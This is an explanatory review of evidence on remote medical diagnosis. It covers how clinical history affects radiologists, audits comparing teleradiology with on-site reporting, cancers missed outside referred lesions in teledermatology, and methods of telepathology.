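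Remote radiologists often lack another kind of context, the patient's earlier scans. In *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* (2025), eight experienced readers judged mammograms with and without the patient's previous ones. Overall accuracy was about the same for most types of lesion, but the earlier mammograms significantly improved it for architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape but there is no obvious lump. This is presumably because a reader needs to know what the tissue looked like before. With only eight readers, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit for the other lesions.

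### Learning the question late, or never

The largest effects in Castillo and colleagues' review come from asking the radiologist a specific question. Aubin and colleagues (2010) had six radiologists read 79 MRI scans of the neck to see whether they would report an unusual course of the arteries that run through the spine. When the request gave only the patient's symptoms, none of the reports described it. When the request included a question about these arteries and a definition of the anomaly, all of them did. In Cohen and Ellett's (2012) study of X-rays of children with feeding tubes, radiologists gave the position of the tube's tip in 134 of 141 reports when asked for it and in 4 of 13 when not asked.

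These figures measure what radiologists mention, which can be less than what they see. Anyone trained to read X-rays can usually find the end of a feeding tube. But if the report doesn't mention the tube, a doctor who has only the report can't tell whether the radiologist found it in the right place or never thought about it.

The question can also arrive too late. Berbaum and colleagues (1994) had nine readers look at 64 chest and abdominal X-rays of children, three times each and months apart. In one reading they got the history before they saw the X-ray, in another they got it afterwards, and in the third they got only the child's age and sex. The areas under the ROC curve were:

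| When the readers got the history | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Before viewing | 0.745 |
| After viewing | 0.693 |
| Never | 0.675 |

Radiologists did significantly better when they got the history before reading the images than when they got it afterwards. Getting it afterwards gave about a quarter of the benefit of getting it first, and that smaller gain may have been due to chance.

An ideal judge would reach the same probability whether the history or the image came first. The order can matter for a radiologist, who has to decide where to look and for how long. A history that comes late can change how much weight the radiologist gives to a shadow already noticed, but it can't do much about one they passed over.

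If that explanation is right, a radiologist who learns the question late should search the image again, not just reconsider the first impression. The experiments by Song and colleagues and by Schön and colleagues fit this explanation: their readers also got the history only after a first reading, but they then read every case afresh, and their accuracy rose. Still, the experiment with children's X-rays is the only one in Castillo and colleagues' review that tested timing directly, and it is small.

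A radiologist who learns the question late can still search the image, but a judge who has only a summary would have to go back to the full record.

### What never reaches the radiologist

In hospitals, unlike in these experiments, information often goes missing without anyone deciding to withhold it. Lacson and colleagues (2018) compared electronic requests for 315 scans with doctors' notes on the same patients. According to Radiology Business' *Compared with clinician notes, EHR-based imaging orders are incomplete*, 81% of the requests left out relevant information and 42% conflicted with the notes. Four radiologists judged that these gaps could have affected the interpretation of 43% of the scans and the planning of 8%. The information was already in the hospital's records, so these were handover errors.

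Other information is missing because nobody asked the patient. Maizlin and Somers (2019) told the technologists who took X-rays and ultrasound scans to add notes on the patient's symptoms, including when they began. Radiologists rated the additions as important in 173 of 250 cases (69.2%), more often for X-rays than for ultrasound. Doshi and colleagues (2017) gave a questionnaire to 100 patients having CT scans for abdominal pain. With the answers, one radiologist identified the cause of the pain in seven more cases and the other in four more. The referring doctor may never have recorded some of these details, in which case the error was in collecting them. The technologist is well placed to correct it, because they are often the last person to talk to the patient before the radiologist reads the scan.

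The high percentages in the first two of these studies are opinions about usefulness. A radiologist who calls a note important might have reached the same diagnosis without it, and 43% of interpretations being *possibly* affected does not mean that 43% were wrong. Ridley's *Access to EMR proves crucial for teleradiology* previews a conference poster with a lower figure. At the Medical College of Wisconsin, radiologists reading 2,000 emergency head scans could search the patient's electronic record as well as read the request. The researchers estimated that this access may have prevented significant errors in nearly 10% of cases. This is also an estimate of what might have happened, but it is more relevant because it concerns errors.

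Referring doctors seem to know that they should send more. In a survey described by Brady (2018) in *Radiology reporting*, almost all of them agreed that they needed to give adequate information and state their question clearly. Yet *Incomplete Radiology Requests Are the Norm* (2025) found that while 97% of requests at one Moroccan hospital gave the patient's name, a third didn't say what the scan was for and 65% didn't mention earlier imaging. Even a good request can lose information before it reaches the radiologist. According to *Project to Improve the Transcription of Clinical Order Information*, clerks in some departments copy requests into the radiology system and decide which details to include.

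Radiologists disagree about how much this matters. In *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, 72% were dissatisfied with the histories they received, but 38.5% thought they could write a good report without an adequate history and the same share thought they couldn't. Brady notes that radiologists and referring doctors have less and less contact, and that with off-site reporting they may not know each other. A remote radiologist therefore has fewer chances to make up for a poor request, though only audits can show whether this leads to more errors.

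### When the information misleads

Leslie, Jones and Goddard (2000), in *The influence of clinical information on the reporting of CT by radiologists*, had consultants read the CT scans of 50 consecutive patients before and after seeing the clinical information. Two consultants read each scan, and they changed 19 of the 100 reports. Of the 15 changed reports that the researchers could follow up, ten became more accurate and five became less accurate. In three of those five, the clinical information was wrong. Fifteen cases are too few to show how often clinical information makes a report less accurate.

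Wrong information can affect what radiologists see as well as what they conclude. Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993), in *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, tested this with X-rays of children, some of whom had bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. For half of the X-rays that were difficult to classify, they gave a false history, either "bronchiolitis" for a healthy child or "well child" for a sick one. When a normal X-ray came with a history of bronchiolitis, the radiologists reported more signs of the disease and were more confident about them. But on the difficult X-rays of sick children, the radiologists reported about as many signs with either history.

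The radiologists listed signs that weren't there, so the history did more than change how they weighed the evidence. A referring doctor who gets such a report will take the signs as independent support for the original suspicion, even though that suspicion led the radiologist to report them. Asking the radiologist to list the findings behind the diagnosis would not expose the mistake, because the findings are wrong too.

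The same suggestion can help or harm depending on the patient. Doubilet and Herman (1981) found that readers caught 84% of subtle abnormalities when the history pointed towards them and 38% when it didn't. Readers also raised nine false alarms, all of them suggested by the history. That experiment used only seven cases, and other results are more reassuring. In *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs* (1986), by Berbaum and colleagues, plausible but incorrect suggestions led to very few false alarms. Castillo and colleagues left this study out of their synthesis because they thought its outcome measurements were unreliable.

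Most of the experiments gave readers correct information, which may be why the reviews find so little harm. Loy and Irwig asked future researchers to report how accurate the information was. In Lacson and colleagues' sample, 42% of real requests conflicted with the doctor's own notes, so experiments with correct histories probably overstate how much hospitals benefit from the requests they receive.

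Giving readers the same context can also make a doubtful judgment look more reliable. In *The Effect of Clinical Knowledge on the Evaluation of Sacroiliac Joint Radiography*, readers graded X-rays of the joints between the spine and pelvis, first without clinical information and then knowing that the patients had spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease that affects these joints. Agreement between readers rose from 0.53 to 0.77 on the right side and from 0.61 to 0.86 on the left, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But readers who know the same diagnosis will tend to agree whether or not the X-ray supports it. Accuracy and agreement can also move in opposite directions. When Schön and colleagues' readers looked for cancer in the lymph nodes, the information reduced their agreement from 0.42 to 0.29, while their accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, an increase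 that could have been due to chance.

Knowing how a case turned out is an extreme form of context. Littlefair, Brennan and Mello-Thoms (2016), in *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making*, asked 12 radiologists to read 40 chest images, half of them abnormal, knowing only that the patients had a cough. Two weeks later the radiologists read the same images again, but this time they were told that every patient had later been found to have a lung tumour, and in which lobe. They located more of the nodules, but they also raised more false alarms in the lobe they had been told about and fewer elsewhere. Their accuracy in deciding which patients had a nodule at all did not change. An expert witness or auditor who rereads a scan after the patient's cancer has come to light is in a similar position, and may fault the first radiologist for missing something that was obvious only in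 hindsight.

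## Audits comparing remote and on-site radiologists

Experiments can show how a missing history affects a radiologist's accuracy, but not how often remote reports are wrong in everyday work. Hospitals measure that with audits, in which a second radiologist checks reports written under normal conditions. Two large audits had conflicting results. In a German network, remote reports needed important corrections about as often as in-house ones. In a British national audit, the rate of major discrepancies was nearly three times as high for off-site radiologists as for on-site consultants.

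### The same radiologists reading both kinds of scan

In the Greifswald on-call service, the same 20 radiologists read scans from their own hospital and from the eight smaller ones, which made the comparison unusually clean. Over 21 months, the attending radiologists made clinically important changes to 6.1% of in-house reports (335 of 5,509) and 5.8% of remote reports (98 of 1,700). Storjohann and colleagues had expected the remote reports to be worse, because remote readers had no earlier scans and could not talk to the patient.

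The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.6 percentage points in favour of the remote reports to 1.0 point in favour of the in-house ones. Remote reading is therefore unlikely to be much worse, at least for errors that the attending radiologists could detect. Trainees wrote about 70% of the reports in both groups, so a difference in experience can't have offset a large disadvantage of remote reading.

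The mix of scans may have helped the remote group slightly. Head scans made up 62% of the remote cases and 50% of the in-house ones. If 4% of head scans and 8% of all others needed important changes, the difference in mix alone would lower the remote rate by about half a percentage point.

Storjohann and colleagues also had to exclude reports edited before the next weekday, because the original wording was lost. This removed 234 in-house reports (3.9%) but 21 remote ones (1.2%), partly because doctors on the wards in Greifswald gave feedback during the night. Remote readers seem to have had less of this help. If many of the edited reports originally contained important mistakes, the on-site readers' initial error rate was higher than 6.1%, because their colleagues caught those mistakes before the audit.

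### Off-site companies in the British audit

*The accuracy of interpretation of emergency abdominal CT in adult patients* (Howlett, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2017) covers 4,931 patients who had an out-of-hours CT scan in 2013 for abdominal pain not caused by an injury. Of the 188 radiology departments invited, 109 took part. Most sent data on 25 consecutive patients who later had a laparotomy (an operation to open the abdomen) and 25 who didn't.

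The auditor was a consultant at the hospital that had made the scan. The auditor was instructed to read the images without seeing the original report or knowing who wrote it, then compare this reading with the report. Major discrepancies included those that might change the diagnosis or treatment. For patients who had surgery, the auditor also compared the report with what the surgeon found.

| Author of the first report | Major discrepancies, all patients | Major discrepancies, surgical patients | Reports that did not match the surgeon's findings |
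|---|---|---|---|
| On-site consultant | 3.1% | 3.9% | 11.1% |
| Trainee (registrar) | 4.6% | 6.3% | 16.3% |
| Off-site radiologist | 8.7% | 12.7% | 21.1% |

Off-site reports were 2.8 times as likely as on-site consultants' reports to contain a major discrepancy (95% confidence interval 1.75 to 4.5). The article's text describes this as a comparison with trainees, but its table shows that it is with consultants. The interval is wide because the audit included only 391 off-site reports, 34 of which had a major discrepancy.

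The surgeons' findings make the result more convincing because they don't depend on a second radiologist's opinion. On-site auditors might favour reports written in their own department's style, even without knowing the author, but this probably explains little of the gap between off-site radiologists and on-site consultants. Among surgical patients, the gap is about nine percentage points when auditors judge the reports and ten when the reports are checked against the surgeons' findings.

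### Why the two audits disagree

The radiologists in Greifswald worked for the same hospital whichever scans they were reading. In Britain, the off-site radiologists worked for outside companies and had no connection with the hospital. Some may have trained or been working abroad. German law was also stricter. It allowed teleradiology mainly at night, at weekends and on holidays, and required radiologists to have substantial experience and be within about 45 to 60 minutes of the hospital.

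The off-site radiologists in the British audit were generally at consultant level and still did worse than the hospitals' trainees, so seniority doesn't explain the result. Howlett and colleagues suggest other reasons, including heavy workloads, fatigue, scans outside the reader's specialty, poor clinical information and no access to earlier images. Separating the radiologist from the hospital directly causes the missing information and images. Workload, fatigue and unfamiliar scans depend on how a company organises its work, so it could change them without moving its radiologists on site.

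The time of day may matter too. According to the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Ninth Patient Report of the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit* (2024), hospitals in England and Wales outsource the reading of about 5% of these patients' scans on weekday afternoons and about 65% after midnight. Howlett and colleagues' audit covered only out-of-hours scans, but these included scans from early evenings and weekend afternoons. If off-site radiologists read more of the middle-of-the-night scans, they may have had sicker patients and harder cases.

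Howlett and colleagues checked whether the problem lay with the hospitals that outsource. Major discrepancies were 61% more common in departments that used off-site radiologists, but the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for who wrote the reports. The excess therefore seems to be associated with the off-site reports rather than with weaker hospitals. Lack of feedback is another possible cause, since 22 of the 38 outsourcing departments did not routinely review the reports they received. The departments that did review them had no clear advantage, but 38 departments are too few to rule one out.

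The two audits also covered different kinds of scan. Only about 15% of the remote scans in Greifswald were of the abdomen alone, whereas all the British scans covered it. Abdominal scans may be harder to report. Diagnostic Imaging's *Teleradiology interpretations may differ from final reads* describes a study of a Californian trauma centre by Timothy Platts-Mills and colleagues. Remote and in-house readers had major disagreements on 21 of 297 scans of the abdomen and pelvis (7.1%) and 7 of 160 head scans (4.4%). Storjohann and colleagues cite Thrall's argument that emergency teleradiology works well because it covers a limited range of problems for which readers don't need earlier scans or a history. Readers can probably do without these more easily when looking for a fresh bleed in the brain than when examining the abdomen of a patient who has had several bowel operations.

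The biggest difference may be who checked the reports. In Greifswald, the attending radiologists who checked them, like the on-call readers, lacked the smaller hospitals' earlier images. For in-house patients, they had the earlier images and could see when an on-call reader had failed to use them. They could therefore catch some errors in in-house reports that they would miss in remote ones. If 2% of the remote patients had an important finding that only an earlier scan could reveal, and nobody reported it, the true remote error rate would be 7.8%, but the measured rate would still be 5.8%.

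The British auditors worked at the patient's hospital and had access to its images and records. They could therefore notice what an off-site radiologist had missed for lack of an earlier scan. Some of the errors they counted may be handover errors of this kind, which the German audit could not detect. The British auditors may also have known the surgical findings when they reread some of the scans. Hindsight would raise the error rates for all three groups of readers, but wouldn't by itself explain why off-site radiologists did worst.

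The German audit is the better evidence on the effect of distance. It suggests that radiologists don't misread images more often just because the patient is in another town, but it can't show how many problems they missed because earlier scans never reached them. The British audit shows that the outsourced service that hospitals used in 2013 produced more discrepancies than their own staff did. Howlett and colleagues also conclude that the reporter's location can affect accuracy, but their data can't establish this because the off-site radiologists had a different employer and probably different workloads and feedback.

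To separate these causes, an audit would need to compare a hospital's own radiologists when they work on site and when they work remotely, and do the same for a teleradiology company's radiologists. Assigning scans at random would keep the hardest cases from going mainly to one group. The auditors would also need the patient's full file, including anything the remote readers didn't have.

### How the method of counting changes the rate

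Platts-Mills and colleagues compared remote reports with the final in-house readings made the next day. They found major discrepancies in 32 of 550 scans (5.8%), but attributed only eight (1.5% of all scans) to a misreading by the teleradiologist, one of which led to harm. In the other 24, the second reader may have been wrong, or the images may have supported more than one reading. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the in-house radiologists knew the remote findings, which may have made them more likely to agree. If so, a blind second reading would have produced more disagreements.

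The threshold for counting a disagreement also affects the reported rate. Hohmann and colleagues studied outsourced reports at a London university hospital. According to Storjohann and colleagues, the study found no discrepancy in 79% of the examinations, which means that 21% had at least a small one. *Accuracy of Outsourced Radiology Reports in Emergency Surgical Care* (Obayi, Barghash and colleagues, 2024) cites a diagnostic error rate of 0.8% from Hohmann and colleagues' work. A hospital could use the 21% figure to argue against outsourcing or the 0.8% figure to argue for it.

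The lowest rate comes from the largest study, described in Applied Radiology's *Discrepancies Found Among 5.9 Million Radiological Examinations*. Suzanne Chong, Tarek Hanna and colleagues used the records of Virtual Radiologic, a large American teleradiology company whose radiologists read 5,883,980 examinations between 2012 and 2016. The records showed 8,444 major discrepancies, or 0.14%. But they included a disagreement only if a radiologist at the client hospital noticed it and chose to report it, and a company committee then decided whether it was major.

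The reported discrepancy rate is much higher when on-site radiologists have to rate every report. Pfeifer and Dinh's *Discrepancy rates of preliminary and final reports for after-hours pediatric teleradiology interpretations* (2021) examined 8,778 consecutive reports for a children's hospital with this requirement. The on-site radiologists judged that 1.6% contained a discrepancy that would change the patient's care. If the true rate at Virtual Radiologic had also been 1.6%, its clients would have reported only about one in eleven such discrepancies. The patients and types of examination differed, so this only illustrates how much voluntary reporting could miss.

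A database of millions of examinations can reveal patterns that a small audit can't. Chong and colleagues found that matching common examinations to a radiologist's specialist training made no significant difference to the discrepancy rate. For advanced examinations, major discrepancies were 45% more common when the radiologist had the matching training. Perhaps the company sent specialists the hardest cases, or clients were more likely to report disagreements about those cases. Because reporting was voluntary, it's unclear whether either explanation is right or the specialists were less accurate.

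Surgical findings are a more independent reference standard, but they exist only for patients who have an operation. In *Discrepancy Rates in Acute Abdominal CT*, Redman, Ntampakis and colleagues (2024) compared CT reports with what surgeons found in 71 emergency cases at Ealing Hospital in London. In-house radiologists reported scans during the day, and an outside company reported them out of hours. Redman and colleagues give discrepancy rates of 5.6% for the company and 9.9% for the in-house radiologists, the reverse of the British national result.

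These percentages are wrong because each group's discrepancies were divided by all 71 scans. The company read 40 scans and had four major discrepancies (10.0%), while the in-house radiologists read 31 and had seven (22.6%). The company's rate was still lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The surgeons also began the audit after noticing an unusual number of operations in which nothing was found wrong, so they may have picked a hospital where discrepancy rates were already high.

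Redman and colleagues defined a major discrepancy as one that led to the wrong surgical management and harmed the patient. They acknowledge that many of the patients reported to have appendicitis would have had the same operation anyway, but they counted these cases because the report had understated the severity of the disease or missed another condition, such as endometriosis. Applying their definition more strictly would have lowered the major discrepancy rates for both groups.

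Audits that check scan reports against surgical findings also miss patients whose scans were wrongly reported as normal and who therefore never had an operation, so these audits are a poor guide to how often radiologists make this error. Only 23 of the 2,363 surgical patients in Howlett and colleagues' audit had a normal CT report, and surgeons found disease in 13 of them.

The rates of major discrepancies in remote reports therefore range widely:

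| Source | How disagreements came to light | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Radiology | Client radiologists chose whether to report them | 0.14% |
| Pfeifer and Dinh | On-site radiologists rated every report | 1.6% |
| Diagnostic Imaging | In-house radiologists gave a final reading the next day | 5.8% |
| Storjohann and colleagues | Attending radiologists at the reading hospital proofread the reports | 5.8% |
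| Howlett and colleagues | Auditors at the scanning hospital reread the images blind | 8.7% |
| Redman and colleagues | Surgeons compared the reports with what they found | 10.0% |

The rate tends to rise as the checking becomes more thorough and more independent of the first report, but patients and definitions vary too much to say how much of the 70-fold range is due to the checking. In-house reports show a similar effect. Howlett and colleagues cite a study of abdominal CT in which a second reading led to clinically important changes in 146 of 1,071 reports (14%), more than four times the rate they found for on-site consultants. A hospital that compared its own strictly audited staff with a company's voluntary figures would therefore make the company look far better than it is.

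### What outsourced reports leave out

A remote report can contain no errors and still give the surgeon less information than an on-site one. Obayi and colleagues counted which organs and structures radiologists mentioned in 192 reports on emergency abdominal scans at North Manchester General Hospital, 113 written by the hospital's own radiologists and 79 by an outsourced service.

The outsourced reports mentioned nine of the twelve structures significantly less often than the local reports did. They covered the blood vessels in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the local reports, and the lymph nodes in 67%, compared with 83%. Both sets of reports covered the liver in about 90% of cases.

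The format of the reports could explain some of this gap. Structured reports, which go through the organs in a list, made up 29% of the local reports and only 13% of the outsourced ones, and all 43 of them mentioned the lymph nodes. Among reports in ordinary prose, 76% of the local ones and 62% of the outsourced ones did. Most of the gap remains without the structured reports, although with so few reports the remaining difference could be due to chance.

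Nobody reread the images, so the study can't show whether the outsourced radiologists missed anything. They seem to have looked beyond the question asked, since they reported incidental findings in 20% of cases, compared with 18% for the local radiologists. But a radiologist may check the lymph nodes, see nothing unusual and not mention them. That information is then lost in the handover, and the surgeon can't tell whether the radiologist checked the nodes, just as a doctor can't tell whether the feeding tube was checked if the X-ray report doesn't mention it.

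### The growth of outsourced reading

Outsourced reading of CT scans has become routine in emergency surgery in England and Wales. In the fourth year of the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit, outside services reported 14.1% of the CT scans done before emergency bowel surgery. The share was 19.1% in the seventh year, 26.3% in the eighth and 30.8% in the ninth, which ran from December 2021 to March 2023.

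The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Tenth Patient Report of the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit* (2025) covers April 2023 to April 2024. Excluding scans done before patients were admitted, outside services reported 7,070 of 21,169 scans, or 33.4%. The previous year's share was 30.8%, so outsourcing was still growing, though more slowly. The report's tables give the outsourced share as 30% because they calculate it as a share of all patients, including those who had no scan.

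The main reason for outsourcing is a shortage of staff. The Royal College of Radiologists puts the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30% and says that almost every department now outsources some of its work. The sharing of patients' earlier results has not kept pace with outsourcing. The college explains in *Radiology reporting networks* (2022) that most hospital trusts exchange images through a portal that usually doesn't include the reports. A radiologist elsewhere may therefore receive an old scan without the conclusions of the person who first read it.

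The death rate within 30 days of surgery fell while outsourcing grew, from 11.7% in the audit's first year to 8.1% in the tenth. TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Emergency laparotomy* (2026) gives the same figure for the eleventh report, published in October 2026. But other improvements in care over the decade could easily hide some deaths from misread scans.

Surgeons also talk less often to outsourced radiologists. In the tenth report, the two teams spoke directly before surgery in 28.8% of the most urgent cases reported in-house and 17.5% of those reported by an outside service. A conversation lets the surgeon supply details missing from the request and ask about anything the report doesn't mention. Redman and colleagues cite an American study in which talking in person with a radiologist changed the surgeon's view of the diagnosis in 43 of 100 cases. The study doesn't show that all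 these changes were improvements, but it suggests that surgeons often understand a case differently after a conversation than after reading the report alone.

A second reading by an on-site consultant can catch some of the remaining errors, if it comes in time. In Howlett and colleagues' audit, 1,256 patients had such a second report. For some of them, a trainee rather than an off-site radiologist had written the first report. The second reports corrected 64 major discrepancies and introduced five. Of the 45 corrections for surgical patients, 14 were not available before the operation.

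## When the gatherer chooses which images the specialist sees

The radiologists in these audits could search the whole region that the CT scanner covered, but a photograph shows only what someone chose to photograph. In teledermatology, a family doctor or nurse photographs a suspicious mole or patch of skin, and a dermatologist elsewhere decides from the pictures whether the patient needs treatment. If the patient also has a melanoma on their back that nobody photographs, the dermatologist cannot find it.

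That would be a collection error, and skin clinics have an unusually direct way to count such errors. A dermatologist who sees the patient in person can judge the referred lesion, then examine the rest of the skin and record what the referral left out.

### Cancers outside the referred lesion

In *The Importance of a Full Clinical Examination*, Aldridge, Naysmith and colleagues (2013) studied full skin examinations of 1,851 patients at two Scottish skin cancer clinics. The dermatologists found 38 melanomas, 14 of them (37%) outside the referred lesions. A specialist who judged only the referred lesions would have missed those 14. With so few melanomas, the true share could plausibly be from 23% to 53%. The share also differed widely between the clinics, at 5 of 9 melanomas in Glasgow and 9 of 29 in Edinburgh.

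In ten of the 14 cases, the referred lesion was not malignant. In those cases, a remote specialist could have answered the referring doctor's question correctly and still sent the patient home with an undiagnosed melanoma. Four of the 14 melanomas were probably in the referring doctor's view during the original examination. Aldridge and colleagues don't know whether the doctors overlooked these melanomas or saw them and thought they were harmless. Either way, a doctor who picks one lesion to refer has already made a diagnostic judgment about the others, usually with less training than the specialist.

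Omara, Wen and colleagues (2020) reviewed the records of 4,726 patients who had a full skin examination at urgent clinics in London and Oxford (*Identification of Incidental Skin Cancers Among Adults Referred to Dermatologists*). Of 1,117 malignant lesions, 242 (21.7%) were incidental. Most of these (197) were basal cell carcinomas, which can do a lot of local damage but rarely spread. Of the 215 melanomas, 25 (11.6%) were incidental, less than a third of the Scottish share.

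Both studies estimate what a specialist would miss by reviewing only the referred lesion, but the dermatologists saw the patients in person, so neither study tested teledermatology. An actual service might miss less, for instance if its photographs also show the surrounding skin.

The gap between the two melanoma shares is too large to be due to chance alone. Hanson, Kingsley-Loso and colleagues, in *Incidental melanomas detected in veterans referred to dermatology*, provide a third estimate, from a clinic for American veterans in Minneapolis. Dividing the melanomas by the number of patients shows where the difference comes from:

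| Study | Melanomas in the referred lesion, per 1,000 patients | Melanomas elsewhere, per 1,000 patients | Share elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldridge and colleagues | 13.0 | 7.6 | 37% |
| Omara and colleagues | 40.2 | 5.3 | 12% |
| Hanson and colleagues | 8.4 | 5.1 | 38% |

The three clinics found unexpected melanomas at fairly similar rates, between five and eight per 1,000 patients. The London and Oxford clinics found many more melanomas in the referred lesions. Their patients came through an urgent pathway meant mainly for suspected melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, while the Scottish clinics took referrals for any suspected skin cancer. If a clinic receives more patients with obvious melanomas, unexpected ones will make up a smaller share of the melanomas it finds, even if its referring doctors overlook just as many. The rate per patient is therefore a better guide than the share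 to what single-lesion review would miss.

The 11.6% may underestimate what photographs would miss, because Omara and colleagues also counted a lesion as referred if the patient pointed it out before the examination began. A dermatologist who receives only a photograph of one mole doesn't hear the patient mention another.

Omara and colleagues recommend that anyone whose lesion looks suspicious in a photograph should also come in for a full skin examination. In their sample, this would have meant examining 1,654 of the 4,726 patients, assuming the same lesions looked suspicious in photographs as in person. These examinations would have found 181 of the 242 incidental cancers, including 17 of the 25 incidental melanomas. The other 61 cancers, eight of them melanomas, were in patients whose referred lesion looked harmless. Three of those eight melanomas were in one person.

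### What happens in actual teledermatology

Dermatologists seem to judge photographed lesions well. A Swedish county had its doctors send pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. According to *Teledermatology and Teledermoscopy for Melanoma Care Pathways*, the service handled 94 of 95 melanomas correctly, although the researchers did not follow patients long enough to be sure that no others would be found later. Eid, Elaribi and colleagues (2026), in *Outcomes of Risk-Stratified Face-to-Face and Teledermoscopy Pathways for Skin Lesion Referrals*, cite a review of seven studies in which teledermatology had a sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of 84.3% for skin cancer.

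That sensitivity applies only to lesions in the photographs. Suppose the photographs omit 21.7% of a group's cancers, as in London and Oxford, and dermatologists recognise 94.9% of the rest. Out of 100 cancers, dermatologists would not see about 22, would misjudge about four and would recognise about 74. Perfect judgment would raise the total only to 78. This illustration is rough because the two percentages come from different patients, but it suggests that collection errors would account for most of the missed cancers.

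In *High rate of incidental detection of skin cancer following teledermatology consultation*, Tejasvi, Trupiano and colleagues (2023) studied 181 patients at a veterans' hospital in Michigan who had a teledermatology consultation and then a biopsy at an in-person visit. The biopsies found 96 cancers in lesions that the referring clinic had photographed and 81 in lesions it hadn't. Only two of the eight melanomas were in the photographs.

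These proportions are higher than in most of the other studies, partly because of how Tejasvi and colleagues chose the patients. They left out people whom the dermatologist had reassured from the photographs alone, who probably had fewer cancers. The patients were also mostly older white men, who have a high risk of skin cancer. Medical Xpress (2011) describes a similar result from 400 patients, almost all white men, with an average age of nearly 78. Dermatologists found 88 cancers in the referred lesions and 61 elsewhere.

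About half of the unphotographed cancers in Michigan were on the head, neck, forearms or lower legs, where the referring clinician could have seen them without asking the patient to undress. The six unphotographed melanomas were all on the back, chest or abdomen. *Incidental lesions found in veterans referred to dermatology* (2015), which covers the same Minneapolis clinic as Hanson and colleagues' study, similarly reports that more than half of the incidental cancers were on the head and neck, but that the most common site for incidental melanomas was the back. Examining clothed patients more carefully would therefore find many of the less dangerous cancers but few of the melanomas.

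*Assessing the Diagnostic Accuracy of Teledermatology Consultations* (Gerhardt, Foels and colleagues, 2021) covers a year of consultations at another veterans' clinic. The remote diagnosis matched the in-person one in 75.3% of cases. Seeing the patient in person led to additional diagnoses for 60.2% of patients, but only 8.4% of patients had an additional malignant diagnosis.

A wider photograph gives the dermatologist a chance to correct the referrer's choice of lesion. Tejasvi and colleagues cite earlier work in which teledermatologists detected skin cancers that the referring clinician had not mentioned. In New Zealand, family doctors using the suspected skin cancer pathway must send a picture of the surrounding region as well as close-ups. Jones and Oakley (2021), in *Are We Missing Something?*, compared this pathway with a clinic where trained nurses take the pictures. A specialist later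 saw 41 patients from the doctors' pathway and 91 from the nurses' clinic. At least one further lesion of concern was found in 20% of the doctors' patients and 24% of the nurses' patients. These are presumably percentages of the patients seen in person, since 20% of all 481 patients on the doctors' pathway would be more than the specialist saw. Only two of the further lesions were melanomas, both in patients from the doctors' pathway.

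The nurses also photographed lesions that weren't in the referral on 78 of their 400 patients, and the teledermatologist judged 73% of these lesions to be malignant. The teledermatologist was judging from images rather than biopsies, so the true figure may be lower. Still, it suggests that a gatherer with some training and permission to add to the request can prevent many collection errors, although the 24% shows that the nurses didn't prevent them all.

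One comparison is more favourable to teledermatology. In *Incidence of melanoma and keratinocytic carcinomas in patients evaluated by store-and-forward teledermatology*, dermatologists detected skin cancer in 9.5% of patients seen in person and 5.8% of those assessed from photographs. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Much of the raw difference may therefore come from clinics sending higher-risk patients for an in-person visit. But a comparison like this could easily miss a modest drop in detection caused by using photographs.

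Some services make that kind of sorting their policy. At the Welsh service that Eid and colleagues evaluated, consultants read each referral and send patients who are frail, at high risk or have poor images to a clinic. In the second half of 2025, a dermatologist saw 201 patients at the clinic and found 60 cancers in the referred lesions and 24 elsewhere on their skin. These counts include cancers that had not yet spread below the surface layer of the skin. The same dermatologist assessed 378 other patients from images and discharged 206 of them straight away. Nobody examined the rest of those 206 patients' skin as part of that assessment, so the number of missed cancers is unknown. If 1.7% of the 206 had a cancer elsewhere, as in Omara and colleagues' patients with harmless-looking lesions, that would be three or four people.

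### Three ways to show a pathologist a slide

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue on glass slides under a microscope. A hospital without a pathologist can post the slides, but they may take weeks to arrive or break on the way. *Telepathology* means sending images instead. Shepherd and Gordetsky (2025), in *Digital Pathology Allows for Global Second Opinions for Urologic Malignancies*, describe the main methods, which differ in who controls what the pathologist sees:

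| Method | Who chooses the view | What the pathologist may never see | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | The sender | Anything outside the chosen images | A microscope camera and a basic internet connection |
| Remotely steered microscope | The pathologist | Any slide that nobody loads | A motorised microscope, a live connection and a technician |
| Whole-slide scan | The pathologist | Tissue that the scanner skips or blurs | An expensive scanner and a gigabyte or more of storage per slide |

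In a variant, the sender moves the slide under a microscope while the pathologist watches on live video. The pathologist can ask to see another area but still depends on the sender to find it.

Still images can work well when the pathologist is free to refuse a case. In *Implementation and Validation of Telepathology Triage at Cancer Referral Center*, Mpunga, Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues (2016) tested still images at a rural hospital in Rwanda. For most of the study, technicians had to upload 12 to 16 photographs of each case for pathologists to review. The hospital also sent the glass slides to Boston, where pathologists made the final diagnosis. For malignant cases, the remote diagnosis matched the one made from the slides 93% of the time in the first two phases and 97% in the last.

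Those figures cover only the cases that the remote pathologists were willing to diagnose. The glass slides showed cancer in 512 cases, and the remote pathologists had confirmed it in 194 of them (38%). Suspected blood cancers went to Boston automatically because they needed special tests, and other cases needed extra stains. But in the first phase, the most common reason for not giving a remote diagnosis was "need entire slide", which accounted for 48% of the cases left undiagnosed. The pathologists could tell that the images might be missing something, so they waited for the glass slides. This kept errors down, but the patients did not get a quick diagnosis. Before the study, the typical wait between staining a slide and getting a diagnosis was 32 days.

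Abdirad, Sarrafpour and Ghaderi-sohi (2006), in *Static telepathology in cancer institute of Tehran university*, sent outside consultants an average of eight images per case. The cases were unusually hard, since the institute's own experts had already failed to settle them. The consultants reached a definite diagnosis in 88 of 160 cases (55%), had major disagreements in 30 and recommended further tests in 42. The 55% can't be compared with the 97% in Rwanda, because it measures how often the consultants reached a diagnosis rather than how often they were right.

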